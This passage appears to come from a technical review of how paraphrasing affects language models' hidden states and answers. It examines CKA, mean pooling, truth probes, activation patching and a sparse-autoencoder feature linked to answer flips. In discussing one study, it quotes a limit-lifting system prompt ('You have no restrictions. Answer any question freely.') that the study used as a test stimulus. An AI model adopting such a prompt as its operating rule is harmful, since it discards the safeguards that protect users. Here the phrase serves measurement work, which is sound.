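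CKA can't support the second half of that conclusion. If a safety instruction adds the same vector to the state of every token in the query, centering removes the vector and CKA stays at 1, however strongly later layers respond to it. The paper cites Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction controls whether models refuse requests. Shifts along one direction are the changes CKA is most likely to miss.

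Usama and Chang prove that CKA drops roughly in proportion to the square of the change in the states. If the change is a tenth of the size of the centered states, and those states lie mainly along one direction, CKA drops by at most about 0.02, which keeps it above their threshold. But the gap between the logits of two answers changes in direct proportion to the change in the final state, so a change large enough to flip a close decision may barely lower CKA.

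The paper also reports a correlation of 0.997 between safety instructions and the permissive instruction "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." It takes this to mean that the two kinds of instruction use nearly identical pathways. But the correlation is between two curves, each showing how far CKA drops at each layer relative to no system prompt. It doesn't compare the states under the two instructions, so instructions that pushed the states in opposite directions by equal amounts could produce the same curve.

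(The paper also places its threshold about 300 standard deviations below the average for identical prompts. With the reported average of 0.997 and standard deviation of 0.003, the figure is about 16. The threshold affects the results more than this suggests, since the highest share of layers in any of the 14 models rises from 54.5% with a threshold of 0.90 to 81.8% with 0.99, although the ranking of the models hardly changes.)

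The study has better evidence that a low CKA matters. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the states of the five layers with the lowest CKA changed the output more than replacing those of the five with the highest. This test used ten programming requests and measured how much of the output was code, so it provides evidence about roles and formats but little evidence about safety instructions.

Usama and Chang also compared CKA with two other measures. It correlated at 0.99 with Procrustes distance, which first rotates one set of states to match the other as closely as possible, but at only 0.03 with cosine similarity. The agreement with Procrustes distance is weak confirmation, because both measures disregard rotations. The low correlation with cosine similarity, which does respond to rotations and constant shifts, shows how much can depend on the metric.

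The tokens in free paraphrases don't match, so researchers have to use one row per question instead of one per token. The score then describes the whole set of questions, so researchers can't use it to identify which questions' answers flip.

### Last-token states and mean pooling

Before comparing prompts, researchers have to choose which vector represents each one. One advantage of using the last token's state is that it alone determines the next-token prediction at the last layer.

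At earlier layers, the activation at a prompt's last token depends heavily on how the prompt ends. It may also lack information that attention brings to that position only in later layers, so a difference between two prompts' activations there doesn't mean that the model represents their meanings differently.

Mean pooling weights every position equally. Suppose two prompts share a 180-token instruction and end with different 20-token questions. The states for the instruction are identical at every layer, because tokens can't attend to what follows them. The difference between the two averages is therefore a tenth of the difference between the averages for the questions alone. The prompts will look very similar even if the model processes the questions quite differently.

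Averaging also mixes states with different functions. At the last layer, the states at earlier positions are predictions of words already in the prompt, and these predictions have little to do with the answer.

A few tokens can also dominate the average. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates with extreme values respond strongly to full stops and to the first token. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the states of first tokens had an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions.

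If the first token's state is also much longer than the others, it dominates the average in mean pooling. For example, if it has length 1,000 and the others have length 10, then in a 20-token prompt it contributes a vector of length 50 to the average, and the other 19 tokens together contribute at most 9.5. If all prompts begin with the same token, any two 20-token prompts will therefore have a cosine above 0.92. In a 10-token prompt, the first token contributes a vector of length 100, so the averages for a 10-token prompt and its 20-token paraphrase will be about 50 apart just because their token counts differ. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids both problems.

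The layer where a result appears can depend on which kind of vector is used. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared the similarity of words in the hidden states of eight instruction-tuned models with the similarity implied by the models' own responses in word-association tasks. When a prompt asked about a word's meaning or gave one of the tasks, the hidden states agreed best with forced-choice responses in the early to middle layers. When the researchers averaged a word's states over many ordinary sentences, the best agreement came in later layers. Similarly, paraphrases may converge at a certain layer for one kind of vector but not for another.

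### Controls for a similarity study

A study of paraphrases needs two kinds of comparison prompt. Unrelated prompts provide a baseline for how similar any two states are at a given layer. They should match the paraphrases in layout, ending and approximate length, so that these features can't explain a difference in scores between paraphrases and unrelated prompts. Look-alike prompts, such as those in the triplet test by Rizwan and colleagues, share a topic and vocabulary with the original prompt but differ in meaning, so they help show whether a high score reflects more than that overlap.

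Researchers also need to decide how to center the states. Subtracting one average computed over all wordings leaves a constant shift between two templates in the data, while subtracting a separate average for each template removes it. Doing both is useful because templates that look similar only after separate centering differ mainly by a constant shift. That shift might explain the flips, so researchers shouldn't discard it as noise.

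Using several metrics helps only if they respond to different things. Using both CKA and Procrustes distance adds little over using one of them. Raw distance, centered cosine similarity and a measure based on the output matrix can together separate changes in vector length, direction and predicted tokens. If only the raw distance grows with depth, the most likely cause is that the vectors are getting longer.

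Finally, we need to compare the scores with the model's answers. The most direct test is whether paraphrase pairs that get different answers have less similar internal states than pairs that get the same answer, among questions of similar difficulty and rewordings of similar size. The comparison should also include the model's margin on the original wording, which is the lead of its preferred answer over the next best. A small lead is easily reversed, so the margin may predict which answers change without any information about the second prompt. If adding a similarity score doesn't improve that prediction on new questions, there is little reason to think the measured difference between the states explains the changes.

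## Whether the internal answer itself survives rewording

If a read-out failure causes a flip, the right answer must be present in the hidden states under both wordings. The studies in which probes beat the model's own answers don't settle this, because they mostly used one wording per question. Truth probes allow a more direct test. They are usually linear probes that a researcher trains on statements labelled true or false. With a learned direction w and offset b, such a probe turns a last-token state h into a probability:

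p(true) = σ(w·h + b)

The usual score is AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, and one no better than chance gets 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones.

After rewording the statements, the researcher can test the old probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or train a new one on the reworded statements (a refitted probe). Doing both lets the researcher distinguish three cases.

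| What rewording does to the internal answer | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in the same direction | Works | Works |
| Moves it to another direction | Fails | Works |
| Removes it, or makes it unreadable to this kind of probe | Fails | Fails |

Suppose a rewording rotates every state by R and adds the same vector c, so that h′ = Rh + c. The frozen probe's score becomes

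w·h′ = (Rᵀw)·h + w·c

The constant w·c doesn't affect the ranking, but the probe now reads the original state along Rᵀw instead of w, and Rᵀw may be unrelated to truth. A refitted probe can use Rw and rank the statements exactly as before. So a frozen probe's failure can't show that the model has lost the answer.

### Unsupervised probes and their prompts

The first worries about wording came from probes trained without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which appends "Yes" and "No" to each question and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimise

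(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages assigning 0.5 to both. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across six models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 prompts per dataset to reduce the effect of any one wording.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this objective doesn't single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, makes both terms zero. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, many CCS probes on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) learned to detect the added word instead of the review's sentiment.

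Farquhar and colleagues also tried three prompts that a researcher might plausibly use with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Chinchilla, unsupervised probes did better when the prompt included an instruction to read each question literally and avoid common myths. The differences were less systematic in two 11-billion-parameter T5 models. The instruction is more than a paraphrase because it warns against the errors that the dataset tests for. Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the unsupervised failures don't show that the answers were missing. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth.

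### Frozen probes on new wordings

Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes trained with labels failed on negated versions of their training statements. Negation changes the meaning, but these failures show how a probe can succeed without finding truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, as if they detected whether the subject and the fact belonged together but ignored the "not". Probes from the middle layers transferred well to negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that this transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

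Some frozen probes generalise beyond the words they saw in training. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamines probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.96 in Llama-2 13B and 0.99 in Llama-2 70B, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.50.

Results for closer rewordings are mixed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The direction's AUC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing words lowered the AUC about as much as rewriting the sentence or translating it into another language and back. This suggests that the direction didn't weaken gradually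 as the wording changed, and it may instead have depended on something specific to the original questions. A direction found after fine-tuning on wrong answers also may not represent ordinary knowledge.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much better stability. In Qwen2-7B, correct and incorrect answers differed about 17 times as much as rephrasings of the same answer, and rephrasing lowered a probe's performance by only 7.2%. But the rephrasings only added openings such as "To be precise," to the answer and left the question unchanged. The comparison also used directions chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers, which favours a high ratio.

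Layer depth may explain part of the disagreement. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained probes on four of five wordings of an instruction and tested them on the fifth, holding out each wording in turn. The probes detected the instruction in the held-out wordings at layers 24 and 32 but not at the earlier layers tested. However, they detected what the prompt asks the model to do, and the model's answer could stabilise at a different depth.

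### The brittle-knowledge study

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) refitted their probes after each alteration so that they could attribute poor performance to the model's states rather than to an outdated probe. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. Their data were simple true and false statements from the True-False dataset, and questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, each joined to a right or wrong answer.

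They altered the text in five ways. They added one to five typing errors, inserted punctuation as often as every five characters, negated the statement, translated it into French or Spanish, or changed its word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They measured how unfamiliar the result was to each model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

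Perplexity is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. For OLMo, whose training data are public, versions of the dataset with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that appeared less often in the training data (a correlation of −0.69).

Haller and colleagues compared a linear probe, a small neural-network probe, and P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether a statement is correct and uses the probabilities of its answer letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, and their AUC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of AUC against perplexity for the neural-network probe and P(True). A more negative slope means a faster decline.

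| Model | Probe, True-False | P(True), True-False | Probe, MMLU | P(True), MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. They call their slopes of probe AUC against perplexity standardized, but a slope between two standardized variables can't fall below −1, so the slopes they report below −1 must use other units. If they use raw perplexity, the slopes are hard to compare across models, because perplexity is calculated separately for each model. For example, if the same typing errors lower the probe's AUC by 0.1 in two models but raise perplexity by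 50 in one and 100 in the other, the first model's slope will be twice as steep despite the equal drop in AUC.

Comparing the two measures within one model avoids this problem. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probe declined much faster than P(True). Unless P(True) started much lower, it could still separate true from false altered statements when the probe no longer could, so the probe must have missed information in the model.

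The choice of layers may explain this. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from the end and the last. In an 80-layer model, this skips the layers between about 35% and 90% of the depth. They also chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and used it for the altered ones, so they could have missed an answer that became readable at a different layer.

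The Gemma results don't fit the general conclusion well. For the linear probe, seven of the eight Gemma slopes are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. Perfectly stable states would give this result, but so would a probe that never worked. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its AUC was only 0.59 before any alteration.

A typing error can change a name or a date, so even a perfect reader would lose some accuracy. Translation is a better test because it should preserve the fact. It lowered the AUC in Llama-3.1-8B without raising perplexity much. This is some evidence that middle layers do not fully absorb a change of language, although translation errors could have contributed to the drop. Negation had almost no effect on refitted probes, which suggests that the frozen probes in earlier work failed because the direction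 had changed. None of the alterations is an ordinary paraphrase, because Haller and colleagues considered it too hard to generate paraphrases that were both faithful and unfamiliar.

Haller and colleagues also repeated the MMLU analysis using only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly as originally worded. Probes did better on these questions, but their performance declined at a similar rate (−0.67, compared with −0.53 for all questions). The researchers didn't check whether the model still answered the altered versions correctly, so the decline can't be matched to cases where the model's answer became wrong.

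### How far the states move

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured how far paraphrasing and other changes to a question moved models' internal states. They tested 16 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, varying the question's wording, format, context and language. For each kind of change, they fitted one rotation, scaling and shift that best mapped the new last-token states back to the originals, then tested this mapping on held-out items.

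This shared map removed 93.2 to 95.8% of the squared movement, so most of the movement was common to all the items. When movement is shared in this way, a frozen probe can fail while a refitted one succeeds. But the percentage doesn't distinguish rotation from a constant shift, and a constant shift wouldn't change a probe's ranking.

The movement that remained was still large relative to the differences between facts. Shi and colleagues define an item's stability as

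stability = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the remaining movement divided by the typical distance between two items of the same type. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407, which corresponds to a d of about 1.5. Even after the correction, a fact's state typically moved further than the distance between two different facts. The averages for the 16 models ranged from 0.302 to 0.638, or a d of roughly 2.3 down to 0.6. These figures combine all four kinds of change, so paraphrasing alone may move the states less. Much of the movement could also lie in directions that don't affect the answer.

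The remaining movement is related to behaviour, but it adds little to predicting whether an individual answer will change. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on items it had first answered correctly, using a kind of change they had left out when measuring stability. The model answered 83.8% of the more stable items correctly, compared with 66.3% of the less stable ones. Difficulty could explain some of this gap, since an obscure fact may have both an unstable state and an answer that changes easily. Adding the remaining movement to a classifier that already accounted for the model, the type of fact and the kind of change raised its AUROC for predicting changed answers by only 0.012.

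### Predicting which problems are sensitive

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested whether a model's hidden states reveal that its answer is fragile. They built 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one detail, and used algebra software to check that the detail could not affect the answer. For example, a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s has 36 J of kinetic energy whatever the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly each time, but the log probability of the answer fell by 1.03 when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

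In 140 of the 155 families, an irrelevant number changes, so the prompts are not rewordings of each other. The other 15 restate the same quantity, for example by giving 200 W as 0.2 kW.

Mishra and colleagues called a family sensitive if the log probability of the correct answer fell by at least 0.5 between the first version and any of the other three, a drop in probability by a factor of at least 1.65. Of the 140 families in the main analysis, 70 were sensitive in Qwen, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 25 in both. A family can be sensitive without containing a flip. In one torque problem, Llama gave the same wrong answer, 8, for all four versions. The log probability of the correct answer ranged from about −32 to −35, so the problem counted as sensitive even though that answer's probability was negligible in every version.

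They then trained a linear probe to predict whether the family was sensitive, using Qwen's last-token state after layer 18 of 28, averaged over the four versions. They held out one family at a time from a set of 135.

| Predictor | AUROC for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct | 0.766 |
| Layer-18 sensitivity probe | 0.760 |
| Layer-18 probe after removing the effect of difficulty | 0.738 |
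| Uncertainty of the next-token prediction | 0.727 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Input embeddings | 0.567 |

The sensitivity probe did better than a classifier based on the prompt's words, so its success doesn't come only from recognising certain kinds of text. Difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation, because models may be unstable on problems they find hard. A probe trained only to predict correctness predicted sensitivity just as well. When Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity score that the correctness score explained, the AUROC fell only to 0.738. The state therefore seems to contain some information about sensitivity beyond difficulty as measured by the correctness probe.

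The advantage over the model's ordinary output uncertainty, 0.033 with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, is too small to be reliable. Layer 18 was also the best of the layers tried, and a separate run with the same threshold gave 0.731. Mishra and colleagues report that 71% of the held-out families shared a template structure with families in the training set, which could raise the score further.

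To find out where the sensitivity arises, they disabled attention heads in Qwen on 20 strongly sensitive families, all with a misleading number in the same units as the answer. They measured

recovery = (S − S′) / S

where S is the original drop in log probability and S′ is the drop with the heads disabled. Disabling four heads in layer 16 gave an average recovery of 1.87, and head 11 alone gave 1.85. Random changes of the same size gave 0.02. But a recovery of 1 would already remove the drop. With a recovery of 1.87, a drop of 5 becomes a rise of 4.35, so the model still responds to the irrelevant number, in the opposite direction.

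These experiments suggest that the misleading number affects the computation through attention at a little over half the network's depth. In the apple-counting study, by contrast, the wrong answer settled close to the output. Sensitivity to a distracting number may therefore depend more on how attention routes information than on how late layers read out the answer. The result doesn't extend well to restated quantities, where recovery was below 0.35 for four of the five unit families tested. Disabling attention heads also had no reliable effect in Llama-3.1-8B or in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at the layers tested.

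### Lost knowledge or a moving direction

The best evidence that knowledge itself depends on wording, particularly for translated statements, is that even refitted probes became less accurate. But this shows only that certain probes at certain layers could no longer separate true from false, and Llama-3.1-70B's own judgements seem to have declined less. For ordinary paraphrases, the evidence is explained at least as well by a shift in the direction that separates true from false, since most of the movement Shi and colleagues measured was shared across items.

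Work on transfer between tasks also shows that a probe's failure can come from its training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.3-70B trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so they shared a direction. Training a probe on many wordings might likewise find a direction that survives paraphrasing.

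Comparing the directions of two probes is less informative. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly. But a low cosine similarity doesn't mean that the representation has moved. If true statements raise two coordinates of the state by the same amount, one probe can use only the first coordinate and another only the second. The probes' directions are then at right angles, even though each probe works wherever the other does.

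If rewording changes the direction that encodes the answer, that change could itself cause the model's output to flip. The later layers have fixed weights, so like a frozen probe they can misread an answer encoded in a direction they don't use. The answer would still be present, as the read-out view requires, but the error would come partly from how the earlier layers represented it. Training on varied text may enable the later layers to read several directions, in which case the change would do no harm.

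None of these studies tested truth probes on pairs of paraphrases where the model's answer flips from right to wrong. Such a test would train a probe on several wordings, then apply it at every layer when a new wording produces the wrong answer. If the probe still favours the right answer, that answer has survived the rewording. If it fails but a probe refitted on the new wording succeeds, the model probably still represents the answer, but in a different way. If both probes fail at every layer, lost knowledge is the more likely explanation, though the answer could still be in a form that neither can detect.

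## What happens when internal states are swapped between prompt variants

Activation patching can test whether a difference between the hidden states for two wordings affects the answer, whereas similarity scores and probes can only show that the difference exists. Suppose a model answers one wording correctly but fails on a paraphrase. If copying the last-token state at some layer from the correct run into the failed run corrects the answer, the difference that matters was already present at that position by that layer, regardless of the cosine similarity between the two states.

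A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The two states may have the same effect on later layers, as expected if middle layers absorb differences in wording. Or the relevant difference may be at other positions, such as the words of the question, and reach the last position only in a later layer. To rule this out, researchers would have to patch those positions too, which is difficult because the tokens of two paraphrases rarely line up.

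### The recovery formula and its limits

Researchers usually report how much of the gap between the two runs a patch closes, using the same ratio as the faithfulness score in the multiple-choice experiments:

R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Here the clean run supplies the state, the corrupt run receives it, and each term is a score such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no".

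Two patches with the same R can produce different answers. If the clean run scores +3 and the corrupt run −1, a patch that raises the corrupt run to +1 has an R of 0.5 and changes the answer from no to yes. If the scores are +1 and −3, a patch with the same R raises the corrupt run only to −1, and the answer is still no. R is also unstable when the two runs score almost the same. If the clean run scores 0.2 and the corrupt run 0, a stray change of 0.3 gives an R of 1.5.

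Patching the last-token state after the final layer always gives an R of 1, because that state alone determines the next token. A high R near the end of the network therefore shows only that the state contains the coming answer. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of where in the network the state starts to contain it. Haim and McNamee gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 0.3 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B 144 prompts asking which month comes a certain number of months after another. In one experiment, they shifted the state at the starting month's token towards that of a different month. In another, they shifted the last-token state from the average for one predicted month towards the average for another.

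Swapping the state at the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and swapping the state at the last token worked mainly in the last third. In models like these, a last-token swap in the last third will probably transfer the answer between almost any two prompts, whether or not they are paraphrases. Last-token swaps in early layers have little effect partly because all the prompts end in the same word, so their last-token states hardly differ there.

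A patched run also combines a state from one prompt with the context of another, which no real prompt would produce. Later layers may respond to the mismatch itself. Researchers could measure how much of the effect comes from this mismatch by patching in a state from an unrelated question, or from a third wording that produces the same answer as the corrupt run.

### Overwriting a state at three depths

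Liu and Chu used patching to test their claim that the distance between two prompts' hidden states drives prompt sensitivity. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state with the state from a variant at a quarter, half or three-quarters of the network's depth, and ran the remaining layers with the original weights. This sets the distance at the patched layer to zero. They then compared the correct answer's log probability in the patched run with its log probability in the variant's own run. The table shows the average difference for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge.

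| Depth of the overwritten state | Difference in log probability | As a factor in probability | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12.1 | – |
| One quarter | 1.66 | 5.3 | 33% |
| One half | 1.06 | 2.9 | 57% |
| Three quarters | 0.73 | 2.1 | 71% |

The difference fell in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice benchmarks, and patching at later layers reduced it more. Liu and Chu conclude that the distance between internal states plays a causal role. But patching the last token should reduce the difference more at later layers for any two prompts, even unrelated ones, so this trend isn't evidence about paraphrases in particular. The patch also removes the whole difference between the two states, including its direction. To show that distance matters, Liu and Chu would need to compare the patch with moving the state equally far in other directions.

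The size of the effect at half depth is more informative. More than half of the gap disappears there, so much of what separates the two predictions is already in the overwritten state. Liu and Chu do not say which token position they overwrote. It was probably the last one, since copying every position between prompts of equal length would have made the two runs identical from that layer on. If so, the remaining difference comes from the other positions, which later layers still use unchanged.

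Like the upper limit, the experiment concerns the probability of a single token, so a patch could remove most of the difference in confidence between two runs that already gave the same answer.

### Supporting an option or eliminating the others

Swapping internal states between two runs in both directions can show whether each run then gives the other's answer. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *StateSwap* with two versions of multiple-choice questions, one asking for the correct options and the other for the incorrect ones. A consistent model's replies to both versions should imply the same answer key. The versions aren't strict paraphrases, because they call for different options in reply.

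Gao and colleagues added a new, untrained token to the end of every prompt and padded the instructions so that this token always had the same position. They then swapped the token's whole state between the two versions of the prompt, in layers 11 to 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layers 21 to 40 of 40 in GLM-4-9B. They chose these layers without considering accuracy, because the two versions' states were easiest to tell apart there on 50 calibration questions.

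The table shows accuracy on 17 subjects from MMLU and on MedQA-CH, a Chinese medical exam. Overlap is the number of questions answered correctly in both versions, divided by the number answered correctly in at least one.

| Model and benchmark | Support version | Elimination version | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedQA-CH | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
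| GLM-4-9B, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM-4-9B, MedQA-CH | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

Swapping the states improved the accuracy of both versions. Qwen reached 80.3% on MedQA-CH with a state from the elimination version, although neither version had scored above 77.1% on its own. The swap changed the answers, so later computation depends on these states. But the swapped state did not determine the whole answer, because the two versions would then have traded accuracies and the overlap would have stayed the same. It also did not carry over the instruction, because the elimination run would then have started naming correct options, and its accuracy should have collapsed.

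One possible explanation is that the patched run uses information from both versions, one through the copied state and the other through the rest of the prompt. Gao and colleagues compare the swap with ensembles of the two prompts to distinguish it from pooling the prompts' answers, but the model could also pool information internally. The scoring is another possible explanation, because each accuracy figure combines two runs with slightly different prompts and counts a question as correct only if both runs get it right. A swap that made the two runs agree more often could raise this figure even if neither run became more accurate.

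The accuracies and overlaps also imply how many questions the model answers correctly in only one version. If a and b are the two accuracies and J is the overlap, this share is

(a + b)(1 − J) / (1 + J)

Disagreement between the versions falls from 21.1% to 17.3% for GLM on MMLU, and only from 18.3% to 17.6% for Qwen, so most of it remains after the swap. This is striking in GLM, because the swap there includes the last layer and so forces each reply to begin with the other version's first word. The original instruction can still affect later words through attention.

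### A feature that responds to phrasing

Swapping a whole state can't show which part of it matters. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) looked for a single component in MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about chest X-rays. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature's strength varies with the input. Their dictionary for layer 17 of 34 has 16,384 features, about 77 of which are active at any token.

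In 158 collected pairs of a question and its paraphrase, the model's yes-or-no answer flipped between the two wordings. Feature 3818 changed strongly in many of these pairs. Its strength was 280 to 386 for formal wording such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" and mostly below 50 for casual wording such as "Does this show a big heart?" The word "evidence" can't explain this, since the feature's strength was 342 in a formal question containing that word and 68 in a casual question that also contained it.

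To test whether the feature contributes to flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan removed only its change from the paraphrase's state:

patched state = paraphrase's state − (f_paraphrase − f_original) · d

where f is the strength of the feature and d is its direction. On average, this recovered 44.8% of the difference in the yes-minus-no score (95% interval 40.1 to 49.5%). That is a lot for one direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions. But the answer returned to the original in only 23 of the 158 pairs, although recovery exceeded half in 62. For recovery to exceed half without restoring the answer, the model must have favoured its answer to the paraphrase more strongly than its answer to the original. This was true of at least 39 pairs, so many of these flips were not close calls that a slight push had tipped over.

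The effect varied widely. In 43 pairs, recovery was below 25% and the feature's strength had changed by an average of 82, compared with 241 in the pairs with high recovery. The flips in those 43 pairs must depend mainly on something other than this feature.

As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan applied the same patch to 158 pairs whose answers had not flipped, and the score moved by only 0.03 logits. This small shift would be good evidence that the patch's effect is specific to flips if the feature changed as much in these pairs as in the flipped pairs. If the feature barely changed, the patch subtracted almost nothing, so a small shift would be expected anyway.

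Setting the feature to zero for every question is a stronger control. This lowered the share of questions with a flip from 15.6% to 10.8% on MIMIC-CXR, a set of X-rays from Boston, and reduced accuracy by 1.3 points. Zeroing an equally strong feature that did not predict flips left the rate at 15.4%. On PadChest, a set from Spain, removing feature 3818 lowered the rate from 42.4% to 33.8%. Flips fell by 35% when the paraphrase changed the formality but by 19% when it only replaced words with synonyms, which fits the idea that the feature responds to formality.

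Sadanandan and Behzadan propose that formal wording makes the model more cautious, and so more likely to answer no. Most of their examples fit, but one goes the other way. MedGemma answered no to "Does this show atelectasis?" and yes to "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" Of the 158 flips, 64 went from no to yes. In some of those, the paraphrase may have been the more casual version, but that can't explain the atelectasis example. The feature clearly affects the answer, but not simply by making the model more cautious. The next section covers an attempt to use the same feature to reduce flips by fine-tuning.

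### A shift, a rotation or a richer map

Between one feature and the whole state, there are many ways in which a new prompt could change a model's representations. It could add the same vector to every state, or rearrange the states so that different properties of the content stand out. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* tests these possibilities by fitting maps that turn one prompt's last-token states into another's, in order of increasing flexibility:

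1. A shift, x + b.
2. A rotation (or reflection) with one change of scale for the whole space.
3. A rotation with a separate scale for each axis.
4. An affine map, which can mix the coordinates in any linear way and then shift them.
5. A small neural network.

Every map is the same for all the texts or images that follow the prompt, and the researchers test it on ones they held out. They measure how well a map fits by

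R² = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error with no map)

This R² measures geometric fit and is separate from the recovery score R. To test how a map affects behaviour, they run the model on the first prompt, replace the last-token state at one layer with its mapped version, and check whether the reply correctly addresses the second prompt. They also copy in the second prompt's real state, which shows the most any map could achieve at that layer.

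The tests covered six open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, three text-only (OPT-2.7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three that also take images. Shifts and rotations explained much of the change in the states and moved the answers towards those of the second prompt. The affine map was the first to nearly reproduce how the second prompt arranges the states, and it improved the answers further.

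The first half of the affine result is partly true by definition. Suppose one prompt asks for the topic of a story and the other for its emotion. Under the second prompt, two sad stories about different topics should have similar states. Shifts and rotations preserve the distances between stories, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number, so these maps cannot regroup the stories by emotion. The first map to succeed must therefore stretch some directions more than others, at least when the comparison uses ordinary distances. The improvement in the answers is not guaranteed by definition, so it is better evidence that such regrouping matters.

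These prompts are different requests, so it makes sense that the model's states are rearranged between them. A much simpler map might be enough for paraphrases, which are the same request in different words. Shi and colleagues' results suggest it often is, since a single shared rotation, scaling and shift removed most of the movement they measured. Patching could show whether that shared part also causes answers to flip. If adding one constant vector restored the right answer on many questions, the flips would come from a general effect of the wording. If only each question's own state restored it, the new wording would have changed how the model processed that particular question.

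### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B on 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and a neutral version. The prompt asks whether the actions were justified, and the score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

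A linear probe distinguished the sympathetic from the condemning versions with an accuracy of 0.92 in the pretrained model and 0.97 in the tuned one. But changing from the condemning to the sympathetic version raised the score by an average of only 0.04 in the pretrained model, compared with 12.18 in the tuned one. The paper concludes that instruction tuning connects a representation of framing already in the pretrained model to the verdict.

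In the pretrained model, a probe can find a difference between prompts that barely affects the output. This may have little to do with framing, however. Judging by the confidence intervals, the effect of switching versions typically varied by about 0.6 logits between dilemmas in the pretrained model and by nearly 14 in the tuned one. The pretrained model's choice between yes and no hardly depended on which version it was given. It may not have treated the prompt as a question to answer.

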